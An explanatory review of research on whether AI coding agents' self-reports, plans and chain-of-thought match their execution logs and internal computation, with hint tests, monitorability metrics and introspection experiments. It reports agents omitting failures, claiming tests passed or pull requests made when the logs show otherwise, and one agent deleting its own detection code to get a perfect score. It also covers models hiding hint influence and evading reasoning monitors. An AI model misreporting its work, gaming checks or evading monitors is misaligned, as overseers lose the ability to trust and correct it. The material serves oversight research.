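# Whether AI agents' own diagnostic logs help human overseers, and how selection changes what they show

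## What an agent's diagnostic log is and who writes it

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by calling tools, such as a file editor or a command line. An ordinary program, called the scaffold or harness, passes the model instructions, runs its tool calls and stores the results. A session produces a lot of text, including plans, commands, error messages, progress notes and a closing summary. People who oversee agents use this text as diagnostics, to find out what happened and what went wrong.

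Human overseers rely more on an agent's log as tasks get longer. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes developers who hand over a programming task and later use the agent's summary to decide what to review or accept. Agents that resume the work in a new session also depend on such records. More than a third of the summaries sampled in the paper contained a false or unsupported claim, so it matters which parts of the text the model wrote and which came from somewhere else.

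### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent that runs on a user's own computer. The scaffold first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working environment and the user's request. The model responds with text, which is either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as running a command that lists the files in a folder. If it is a request, the scaffold runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats, hundreds of times in some sessions, until the model writes a message for the user without requesting another tool.

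*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) treats this loop as the most basic piece of agent infrastructure. Some engineers use "scaffold" only for what exists before a run and "harness" for the program that executes the run. In practice the two are rarely separate, because a running harness keeps rebuilding the scaffold's contents.

To open a file or run a test, the model produces text requesting the action, and the scaffold carries it out. The scaffold is an ordinary program that handles every tool call, so it can record each one without the model's help. Codex stores each executed request as two entries with a shared identifier, one for the command the model wrote and one for the output the machine returned.

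The model writes other entries in the same stored conversation itself. Codex gives it a tool for writing and updating a task plan, and the closing message is free text. The chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model generates before it answers or acts, is also free text, and Codex stores it as a short readable summary beside an encrypted block. When a conversation approaches the model's input limit, Codex replaces the history with a shorter list of items, so the closing message from a long session may be based on a condensed version of the early steps.

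### Three records of one session

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, distinguish three records of an agent's work. The stated plan is what the agent says it will do, in prose or in a task list. The execution log is the sequence of tool calls it makes. The self-report is the final message, which describes the work and its outcome. Progress notes and diagnoses that the model writes along the way also count as self-reports. The model writes both the plan and the self-report, but the scaffold writes the execution log as the calls happen, so a reader can check the model's accounts against a record that the model did not write.

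Small pieces of code around each model call and tool call produce the execution log. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes this log as semi-structured because the logging framework fixes fields such as the model's identifier and the type of event, while prompts and messages can contain any text.

An invented session shows how the three records can differ. A developer tells an agent that a shop's March revenue looks too low and asks it to fix the script and recompute the figure. The agent states a five-step plan: read the script, find the problem, fix it, run the tests, and recompute March revenue with current exchange rates, since some customers pay in foreign currencies. The scaffold then logs eight tool calls.

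| Call | Action | Logged result | In the closing summary? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Open the revenue script | 140 lines of code | No |
| 2 | Search the script for its date filter | Filter keeps March orders dated before 31 March | Yes |
| 3 | Count March orders in the database and in the old output | 1,204 in the database, 1,151 in the output | No |
| 4 | Change the filter to include 31 March | File saved | Yes |
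| 5 | Run the tests | 18 passed, 0 failed | Yes |
| 6 | Request current exchange rates | Error: no reply after 30 seconds | No |
| 7 | Open a saved file of exchange rates | Rates dated 31 January | No |
| 8 | Recompute March revenue | 1,204 orders, new total saved | Yes |

The self-report makes four accurate statements: the date filter left out orders from 31 March, the agent has corrected it, all 18 tests pass, and the recomputed revenue covers 1,204 orders. But it omits that the request for exchange rates failed and that the new total therefore uses rates from January. A developer who had read the plan would have particular reason to assume that the rates were current.

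Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich have a measure for this kind of gap. Omission is the share of logged actions to which no claim in the self-report refers. If *L* is the set of logged actions and *M* the subset that some claim matches, then

omission = 1 − |*M*| / |*L*|.

In the revenue session, four of the eight calls have a match, so omission is 0.5. In the real coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured, it averaged about 0.9. The formula counts all actions equally, so it is a limited measure of a summary's quality. A shorter summary that mentioned only the corrected filter, the failed request and the January rates would match three calls and have a higher omission, 0.625, but it would serve the developer better because it leaves out details they don't need, such as the agent opening the script.

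### What there is to log

Three kinds of event matter most for diagnosis, and the revenue session contains all three. An intermediate result is a value the agent obtains that matters for later steps, such as the count of 1,151 orders when there should have been 1,204. A failure mode is a kind of failure that can recur, such as the timeout of an outside service. A decision point is where the agent had several options and chose one. After the timeout, it could have repeated the request or asked the developer, but it opened the saved file.

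A good execution log can record a failure and the decision that follows it in a few lines. *A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a review of how to operate and maintain agents, includes a four-line sample in which an agent calls a weather tool for Singapore, the call times out, the agent falls back on cached data, and its memory stores the tool call as unsuccessful. Some failures leave no error line. For example, when an agent stops before finishing a chain of necessary steps, every entry in its log looks normal.

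Decisions are harder to log, because the entry for an action doesn't show the alternatives or the reasons for choosing it. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) proposes a format with separate fields for intent, observation and inference at every step, along with successive versions of the plan and the reasons for each revision. These fields would make it easy to search thousands of sessions for, say, every decision to use old data. But if the model fills in the intent and inference fields, those entries are still self-reports, even if they are stored in a log.

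### Two forms of self-instrumentation

An agent can produce its own diagnostics in two ways. It can compose an account, or it can write code that logs its behaviour.

In a composed account, the model can write "all tests pass" whether or not a test has run. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case from the development of a system in which coding agents rewrite their own code. When the prompt grew very long, the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote plain text that looked like an execution log, with a test command and a page of passing results, without calling any tool.

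An agent can instead write a line of logging code once, which then produces an entry whenever the program reaches it, regardless of what the model would have written at that moment. But the agent still chose the entry's wording and its position in the program, so a line that prints "upload complete" just before the upload starts will print it even if the upload fails. Agents are also not very reliable at writing such code on request. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,550 code changes that agents had proposed to 81 open-source projects. Agents changed logging less often than human developers in 58.4% of the projects, and they failed to comply with constructive logging requests 67% of the time. Those logs concern the software the agents were working on, not the agents' own conduct, so the figures bear more on skill and diligence than on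 candour.

Logging code also remains a reliable record of events only while the agent cannot edit it. To stop the invented tool calls, Zhang and colleagues had the scaffold insert markers around real tool use, then searched the model's plain text for those markers, since finding them there meant that the model had invented a call. They scored each new agent on how well it avoided this. One agent removed the code that inserted the markers, against explicit instructions. The search then found nothing, so the agent received a perfect score without solving the problem, which Zhang and colleagues call objective hacking. A different line of agents in the same run first improved the logging of tool use so that invented calls were easier to detect, then tried ways of removing them from the output. It reached the second-highest score without objective hacking.

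### Four questions to ask of a diagnostic

Readers can judge a diagnostic by whether it is true, whether it is complete, whether it names the real cause, and whether a person can act on it. A diagnostic can pass one of these tests and fail another, so a single verdict of "accurate" or "inaccurate" doesn't show which ones it passed.

Checking whether an agent's account is true means comparing each claim with the records. Yang and colleagues point out that truth is separate from the success of the work, since an agent can accurately describe an unfinished task or misdescribe one that went well. In one of their cases, a user reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls that were supposed to create the tables and wrote that this ensured they existed. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new routine discarded every block of database commands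 that began with a comment, and all of them did. The agent's short message was correct about the edit but wrong about its effect.

The revenue summary is incomplete because it makes four true statements but omits a failure. Execution logs are much more complete, though they also have gaps. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a logger that writes entries with a delay can put them out of order or lose the last ones in a crash, and recommends that any missing event remain visible as a gap. A log can also record every event but no reasons. In their survey of 90 studies of agent logs, Wang and colleagues found that logging systems commonly record inputs, outputs and timing, while fewer record anything about why an agent acted or what permissions it had.

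The question about cause covers both why the task failed and why the agent did what it did. For the first, the AgentOps survey by Wang and colleagues gives a formal test taken from earlier work. Write a run as σ = (*s*₀, *a*₁, *s*₁, …, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ), where each *s* is a state of the system and each *a* an action. Let *f*(σ) be 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let *g*(σ, *i*) be the run with action *i* corrected. Step *i* is the faulty one if the run failed but would have succeeded with that action corrected, that is, if *f*(σ) = 0 and *f*(*g*(σ, *i*)) = 1.

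In the revenue session, the test identifies two steps as causes. The total would have been correct if the request for exchange rates had worked, or if the agent had repeated the request successfully instead of opening the January file. In a run with two independent faults, the test identifies no step, since repairing one fault leaves the other in place. It still gives "cause" a definite meaning, because a diagnosis that names a cause predicts what a repaired run would do, and someone can carry out that run. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* makes a similar point about logs, which make causal explanations testable against preserved events but do not repair the agent.

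The agent's reasons are harder to establish than its actions. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on explanations of language-processing models, distinguishes plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. For agents, faithfulness is the degree to which a stated reason or step actually produced the behaviour. Yang and colleagues use "unfaithful" more broadly, for any false or unsupported claim about an agent's actions and results. Suppose the revenue summary had listed all eight calls and added that the agent used the January rates because currencies had barely moved since. Its list of events would be complete and accurate. But no logged call compares old rates with new ones, and the model may have composed the reason afterwards because it sounds sensible. The execution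 log cannot show whether that was the real reason, because the choice took place inside the model.

Whether a person can act on a diagnostic depends on the person as well as the text. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that research on the inner workings of neural networks should be judged by how far its findings enable concrete decisions and interventions. The same standard fits agents' logs. A record of several hundred tool calls may be true and nearly complete but still not help a developer work out where to look. In the revenue session, one sentence would have been enough if it had said that the rate service timed out, that the total uses January rates, and that the script should be run again when the service is back.

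### Selection pressure

Developers also choose among agents and train them, and the diagnostics can influence the choice. Selection pressure is any process that keeps, copies or strengthens some agent behaviours over others according to a score. Evolutionary search applies it to whole agents. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of agents and favours high scorers as parents, especially those with few offspring so far. Each parent analyses the logs of its own test runs, proposes an improvement and writes it into its own code, and the system then scores the new agent. Reinforcement learning applies selection within a single model by adjusting its parameters to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes this as giving more or less weight to patterns of computation according to the consequences of the behaviour they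 cause. Neither process requires any intent to deceive. If a grader scored the revenue session from its closing summary alone and took off marks for every failure mentioned, a summary that omitted the timeout would score higher than one that reported it, and repeated training would make such omissions more common. If the grader instead recomputed the total with current rates, omitting the timeout would not raise the score, and an agent that logged the failure and used the entry to repeat the request would score higher.

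## Laboratory tests of whether a model's account matches its computation

In the revenue session, the execution log shows that the agent opened a file of January exchange rates, but not why. To look for such reasons experimentally, researchers plant a cause and check whether the model mentions it, edit the model's written reasoning and check whether the answer changes, or alter the network's internal state and check whether the model reports the alteration. Each method gives evidence, independent of the model's own account, about what caused the behaviour.

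Most of these experiments use exam questions instead of agents' tasks, because a researcher can run the same question thousands of times and count the answers. They also focus mostly on the chain of thought, so their results apply less directly to progress notes and closing summaries.

### Planting a cause

Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint test in 2023. They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert. Models' answers shifted towards the suggestion, but their chains of thought didn't mention it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had influenced the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left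 out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model first answered every question without a hint, then answered it again with a hint pointing to a randomly chosen wrong option. Young counted the hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted option. This happened 10,276 times with the five hints that consisted of added text. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether each chain of thought acknowledged the hint. The measure is

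faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers.

The overall rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate had almost no relation to model size. The kind of hint affected it nearly as much as the choice of model did.

| Hint | Content of the added text | Faithfulness rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
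| Consistency | The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Metadata | A tag beside the question gives this as the answer | 69.9% |
| Grader hacking | The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Unethical information | Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

These percentages depend heavily on the details of the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, almost double its score in Anthropic's test. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgments, and the company serving the model may have updated it in the meantime. When Young replaced the judge with a keyword search backed by a panel of three models, the overall rate on the same answers rose to 82.6%. It is therefore safer to compare scores within one experiment than across experiments.

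Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for words connected with the hint. They appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress acknowledgment of the hint. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked for exactly one answer option, which gave the models little opportunity to discuss their sources. Either way, someone who read only the final answers would have missed most of the mentions.

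Models also give unfaithful reasoning when nobody plants a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used pairs of questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?" A model that argues for "yes" both times probably has an unstated bias towards that answer. The rate of such contradictions was as high as 13% for one production model, but 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on. These rates are much lower than the failure rates in hint tests partly because they are shares of all question pairs, whereas a hint test counts only answers that the hint has already changed.

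### A hint test on the revenue agent

Some answers would match a hint even if the model never saw it, so a careful test has to allow for them. Suppose the developer replays the revenue session 100 times from the moment the exchange-rate service times out. The agent opens the saved file in 20 replays and does something else, such as repeating the request, in the other 80. The developer then adds a comment to the script saying that the finance team prefers the saved rates, and runs another 100 replays. This time the agent opens the file in 70. A second model, called a monitor, reads the chain of thought and finds that the agent gave the comment as a reason in 25 of those 70.

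A simple count would give a rate of 25/70, or 36%. But the agent would probably have opened the file in about 20 of the 70 replays anyway. If *p*₀ is the share of replays in which it opens the file without the comment and *p*₁ the share with it, then the comment must have influenced at least this fraction of the 70:

*R* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁ = (0.70 − 0.20) / 0.70 ≈ 0.71.

That is 50 replays. Dividing the observed rate of mention by *R* gives a sensitivity of 0.36/0.71, or 0.5, out of a maximum of 1. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues derive this formula in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) and show that it matches the one that Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). The measure is lenient because the comment may also have influenced some of the other 20 replays, and the experiment can't identify which replays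 it influenced.

An agent could get perfect sensitivity by citing every comment in every file, so OpenAI's metric, g-mean², also penalizes false alarms. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines it as the monitor's sensitivity multiplied by its specificity, which is the share of negative cases the monitor classifies correctly. If sensitivity is 0.5 and the monitor wrongly attributes the agent's choice to the comment in 3 of the 30 replays where the agent did not open the file, specificity is 0.9 and g-mean² is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes a fuller version that uses the geometric mean of two specificity terms.

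Bürger and colleagues leave specificity out of their score because they doubt that such an experiment can establish true negatives. For example, the comment might have made the agent suspicious enough to ask the developer about the rates. A monitor that attributed that choice to the comment would be right, but the formula would count its answer as a false alarm.

### Editing the reasoning

A model may mention the true cause of its answer without having used that text to reach it. Lanham and colleagues tested this in 2023 on Claude models. They cut the chain of thought short, inserted a mistake into it or paraphrased it, then had the model answer from the edited version and measured how often the answer changed. If removing half the reasoning changes only 2 answers in 100, the model hardly needed that half, which may only justify an answer already reached. If it changes 60, many of the answers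 depended on the removed text. The results varied greatly between tasks, and *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) notes that reasoning seemed less faithful in larger and more capable models.

Later experiments vary what the researcher edits. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) injects an error into the reasoning and lets the model continue from it, to test whether a wrong step constrains the text that follows. This does not test whether the model needs the reasoning, because a model that could answer unaided might still follow a bad step to a wrong answer. An unchanged answer also does not establish that the model ignored the reasoning, because it may have noticed the error and corrected it.

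Deleting a step from a model's reasoning raises another problem, because the model may be able to reconstruct it. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* also describes a method called Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning steps, which instead removes the information in a step from the model's parameters and measures the effect on its prediction. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) compares how important the steps in a chain of thought look with how important they are. It cites evidence that models often keep writing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer, so a clear and sensible step near the end may have had no effect on that answer.

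Editing tests can show that a text influences the answer, but not that the text includes every influence on the answer. An agent might depend on every step it wrote and also on a cue it never wrote down.

### Tasks that require written reasoning

Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that reasoning text is more trustworthy when the model can't do the task without it. A language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) per pass through its network, and each pass allows only a limited number of successive operations. If the task fits within one pass, the model can reach an answer and then write any justification. For longer tasks, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back in later passes, so a monitor can read them too. If they are right, the failures in hint tests are less alarming than they look, because copying a hinted answer takes almost no computation, while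 serious misbehaviour might take a good deal.

Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested the argument on eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each model, they selected 60 graduate-level science questions that it could usually answer. A simple hint stated a wrong answer in a tag beside the question. A complex hint gave a rule, such as a piece of arithmetic, from which the model had to work out the wrong answer. They measured how often the model followed the hint without mentioning it, and subtracted how often it chose the same option with no hint.

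With simple hints, the difference ranged from 0.03 for GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron3-120B to 0.38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, it fell to nearly zero for most models, but was 0.05 for GPT-5.5 and 0.17 for Qwen3.5-122B, which had a different kind of complex hint. A small difference could mean that the model couldn't work out the hint, or that it was less willing to follow one after reasoning about it openly, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The results for Claude Opus 4.8 support the argument more directly, since it often followed complex hints and nearly always mentioned them.

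Models also tended to mention hints that they could have worked out without written reasoning. The rate at which they followed a hint without mentioning it did not exceed 0.30 for any combination of model and hint type. This helps current monitoring, but the models are capable of leaving such hints unmentioned, so training that penalised the reasoning text could remove the tendency to mention them.

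Models differ in how much they can work out without writing down their reasoning. Dhoot and colleagues compared models' accuracy with and without a chain of thought. When multiplying large numbers, most models depended heavily on the chain of thought. It raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by between 0.44 and 0.56, but Claude Opus 4.8's by at most 0.12. A monitor could therefore expect to see the multiplication in GPT-5.5's reasoning but not in Claude Opus 4.8's.

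Bürger and colleagues found that a model may need its reasoning text to reach the answer but still not write down a cause that an overseer wants to know about. They had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, choose among ten thyroid diagnoses from 22 facts about a patient. For their strictest score, they kept only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without reasoning. They then removed one fact at a time and compared at least 1,000 chains of thought generated with the fact to the same number generated without it. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and an entry labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The model almost never gave either as a reason. It often restated all the patient's details at the start, but the researchers counted a mention only if the model used the fact in its reasoning.

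The model may have reasoned through the laboratory values and then added the effect of the patient's sex in a single pass at the end. To test this, Bürger and colleagues took chains of thought that the model had written without the fact. They forced an early answer at 20 points along each one, found the point after which the answer no longer changed, and inserted the fact there. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence must therefore have worked through the reasoning as the model wrote it, even though the text did not show it.

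The two sets of results are compatible. A model that follows a complex hint has to spend several consecutive steps on it, and those steps appear in the text, but a patient's sex can slightly influence many steps that are all about something else. Bürger and colleagues expect a cause to become visible when it requires enough consecutive steps of its own, but they tested only harmless tasks and models of up to 31 billion parameters. On present evidence, the argument from necessity is a much better reason to expect the text to reveal a hidden project that needs its own calculations than to expect it to reveal a bias.

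### Results for current models

OpenAI now reports monitorability in the system cards for new models and has added results to the cards of earlier models, back to o3. The tests come from *Monitoring Monitorability* and are of three kinds. Intervention tests resemble the revenue example. In process tests, the monitor must identify which steps the model took to solve a problem with few possible solution paths, such as a proof that needs a certain theorem. In outcome-property tests, the monitor must identify a feature of the result that a grader can check, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task.

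OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the monitor had lower g-mean² when reading Astra's chain of thought than when reading that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning. Much of the gap arose because Astra's chains of thought were shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. When the two models wrote similar amounts, the gap mostly disappeared at longer lengths, but it persisted in a test about patients' opinions on health questions and in another about destructive actions. In both tests, the planted change shifted Astra's answers, while its reasoning contained a justification that looked independent of the change. Bürger and colleagues saw something similar in a far smaller model.

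Monitors that saw only actions and final outputs did better with Astra than with Sol. Part of this improvement was real, because Astra's final answers cited the patient's opinion more often on the questions that included one. These acknowledgments appeared in the answer and not in the reasoning, whereas Young found the opposite pattern in open models. OpenAI read individual transcripts and found that other differences came from mistakes by the monitor or disagreements between the monitor and the grader.

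Astra can also do much more without written reasoning, including tasks that require an immediate numerical answer. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that the length of task a model can complete this way, measured in human working time, may have grown about tenfold. The argument from necessity therefore applies to fewer tasks. When testers ask it to, Astra can shape its reasoning text far better than earlier models could and can sometimes evade monitors.

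This probably isn't limited to one model. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) links greater ability without written reasoning to better base models and some architecture changes. It links greater control over the reasoning text to reinforcement learning and model-generated training data, and predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more tentative, calling Mythos 5.1's skill at controlling its reasoning text and completing covert side tasks "weak evidence" that the model may be harder to monitor. OpenAI is considering ways to supplement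 reasoning monitoring, including monitors that read the network's internal activity and "confessions", which are separate self-reports that it rewards only for honesty.

### Altering the internal state

Hint tests and editing tests work on text. Anthropic's introspection experiments, first published in 2025, instead change the model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked a model to talk about a certain word, recorded its activations, and subtracted the average activations for other words to get a pattern that represents the concept. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject thoughts, asked whether it detected one and what it was about, and added the pattern to its activations while it answered.

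A trial counted as a success if the model coherently reported an injected thought, identified the concept, and reported the injection before using the word for it. The last condition matters because a model that had already started to write about oceans could infer the injection from its own text. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, Anthropic's production models never reported one. Lindsey also asked unrelated questions to which the normal answer was "no", to check whether injection made the model say "yes" more often, and found that it did not.

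Failure was still the usual result. In one trial, after researchers injected the concept "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and then remarked that the ocean remained calm. When researchers asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the concept. Successful answers often described how the thought felt, but the experiment cannot verify those descriptions.

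In another experiment, closer to asking an agent about a past step, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense, then asked the model about it in the next turn. The model normally called the word an accident. If Lindsey also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations before that reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its account therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, not only on rereading the conversation. But its claim that the word was intentional was false, since Lindsey had written it.

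Other researchers have reproduced the detection of injected concepts but disagree about what it means. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that models detect an anomaly but can't reliably identify the concept, and often name a common word instead. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that detection is accurate but asks whether the model represents its own state at all or just responds to an irregularity and reports it. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) supports the first explanation. It keeps the visible text the same, varies where the injection occurs, and identifies internal components that influence both whether the model reports an injection and which position it reports.

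Training makes a large difference. Rivera and Africa fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to detect injections, and *Can LLMs Introspect?* notes that it detected 95.5% of them with no false positives. Such training may teach a skill specific to the test, so the result doesn't show that the model would report its ordinary reasons any better.

A model's activations often contain information about the causes of its answer that the model doesn't write down. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes an experiment in which Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes predicted whether it would use a hint as accurately as a monitor that read the entire chain of thought. Probes that read the activations after the reasoning was written did better than the monitor.

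### Asking an agent why it chose a step

People also misidentify the causes of their choices. Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes a test very like a hint test. Shoppers compared four pairs of stockings in a row and said which was best. The pairs were identical, yet shoppers chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. None of them mentioned position, and nearly all denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain a choice by inferring a plausible reason for it, much as an onlooker would, and that they are right when the plausible reason is the real one. With a model, an experimenter can also replay the same choice hundreds of times or read text that the model wrote before choosing.

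An agent's logged reason is best treated as a hypothesis, and its credibility depends on the step. Suppose that in the revenue session the agent writes that it changed the date filter because 53 orders were missing from the output. That reason depends on comparing two counts, both of which are in the execution log. Deciding to open the saved exchange rates required no such comparison. The agent could have decided in a single pass, because of the file's name or a comment in the script, and then written as its reason that currencies had barely moved.

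It also matters when the agent writes its reason. A reason written before a tool call could have influenced the call, and a researcher can test this by editing the reason and seeing whether the agent's choice changes. A reason that first appears in the closing summary can't have influenced anything earlier, and the agent may have written it from a condensed history.

If an agent mentions an unflattering cause, such as a comment that revealed which answer the grader expected, the developer has good reason to investigate. A log that mentions no such cause is much weaker evidence that there was none, because models in hint tests often fail to mention causes that changed their answers. Requiring a logged reason for every step would not fix this, because the agent would have to write something even where it had no access to the real cause.

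For an important decision, the developer can remove the suspected cause and replay the step. Bürger and colleagues used about 5,000 hours of processor time on their experiments, so nobody will do this for every entry in a log. But a developer could replay one decision a hundred times, which would show whether the comment in the script mattered even if the agent never mentioned it.

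## Comparisons of agents' reports with their execution logs

Anyone with the execution log can check what an agent claims to have done, but finding out why it made a choice takes an experiment. Five studies from 2026 compared coding agents' reports with their logs, though they looked for different faults. An agent omits something when its report doesn't mention an event recorded in the log. It overclaims when it reports work that the log shows it didn't do. It lies when it also knows the claim is false and makes it to mislead the reader. A log can establish omissions and overclaims, but it doesn't directly record what the agent knew or intended.

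### How much of the work a report mentions

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 coding sessions that developers recorded while working on their own projects. About 83% of the sessions came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split each closing message into separate claims. Fixed rules matched a claim to a logged action if both named the same file or command, and Haiku decided the cases that the rules couldn't.

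Omission, the share of logged actions that match no claim in the agent's report, averaged 90.6% across the 5,115 sessions that had both a report and a log.

Much of this omission results from how short the reports are relative to the sessions. Each claim can match at most one action, so a report with *c* claims has an omission of at least 1 − *c* / |*L*|, where |*L*| is the number of logged actions. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims, so the minimum for a typical session was 1 − 4/59, or 0.932. The median omission was 0.949, which is what a report would score if three of its four claims each matched a different action. The best possible four-claim report would therefore have scored almost the same as the real one. The measure also gives no extra credit to a claim that covers many actions. If an agent correctly writes that it updated all twelve forms, the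 claim matches one edit and the other eleven count as omitted.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also measured recoverability, how well a reader could reconstruct the log from the report alone. They gave the model only the report and asked it to list the actions the text implied, using six types: reading, writing, running commands, fetching from the network, managing tasks or subagents, and other. They told it not to add actions just because an agent would plausibly have taken them. They scored the list with F1, which combines the share of listed actions that are in the log with the share of logged actions that are in the list. The mean F1 was 0.202 and the median was 0.143.

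They describe this as a reader recovering about a fifth of the log, but the lengths of the report and the log limit this measure too. A list of four correct actions, compared with a log of 59, has an F1 of 2 × 4 / (4 + 59), or 0.13. A model that follows the instruction not to pad its list can't score much higher unless the report is unusually long or the session unusually short.

Reports were only slightly less complete in sessions that needed correction. The omission rate was 1.6 percentage points higher when the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, after adjustment for session length and the numbers of actions and claims. Thin reports are therefore normal, and an overseer can infer almost nothing from one about whether the work went badly. Later edits are a rough sign of bad work, though, since developers also change code for other reasons.

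Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many claims were false. The model labeled 35.3% of them as unsupported by the log. To check its labels, the researchers coded 99 claims by hand without seeing them. They agreed with the model on 56% of these claims, and Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.185. The model labeled 67% of the 99 claims as supported, while the researchers labeled 36% as supported. They therefore draw no conclusion from the 35.3% figure.

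They argue that the omission figure survives this failure because a lenient model can only add matches, but the model also rejected 7 of the 36 claims that the hand coding supported. Still, most of its errors were lenient, and the limit set by length would keep omission high in any case.

The hand-coded examples are more informative than the failed measurement. In one session, the agent wrote "All tests pass" after reading and searching the test files without running any tests. In another, it reported creating a pull request (a proposal to merge changes into a project), but the log contained only commands that inspected existing work. Nearly a third of all claims described outcomes rather than actions. Overseers have the most reason to check these claims, but a log of actions often can't confirm them directly.

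### Reports that resemble an abandoned plan

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked whether agents' reports drift towards what they had planned to do. They converted the plan *P*, the log *L* and the report *R* into sequences of the six action types. Let LCS(*X*, *Y*) be the length of the longest sequence of types that appears in the same order in both *X* and *Y*, with gaps allowed. Divergence measures how far the work departed from the plan:

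Div = 1 − LCS(*P*, *L*) / |*P*|.

It is 0 if the log contains every planned step in order and 1 if it contains none. The repair index compares how well the report fits the plan with how well it fits the log:

Rep = LCS(*R*, *P*) / |*R*| − LCS(*R*, *L*) / |*R*|.

A positive value means that the report fits the plan better.

Suppose the agent in the revenue session had stopped after changing the date filter but sent the same closing summary. Its plan was read, read, write, run, run, and its log would be read, read, run, write. The log contains three of the five planned steps in order, so divergence is 0.4. The summary's four claims correspond to read, write, run, run. All four fit the plan but only two fit the log, so repair is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The index detects a real fault here, because the agent reported tests and a recomputation that never happened.

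In the original session, both measures are 0 because the agent did run the recomputation, and the six action types do not distinguish a total based on current exchange rates from one based on January's. The measures therefore miss the one departure from the plan that the developer would have wanted to know about.

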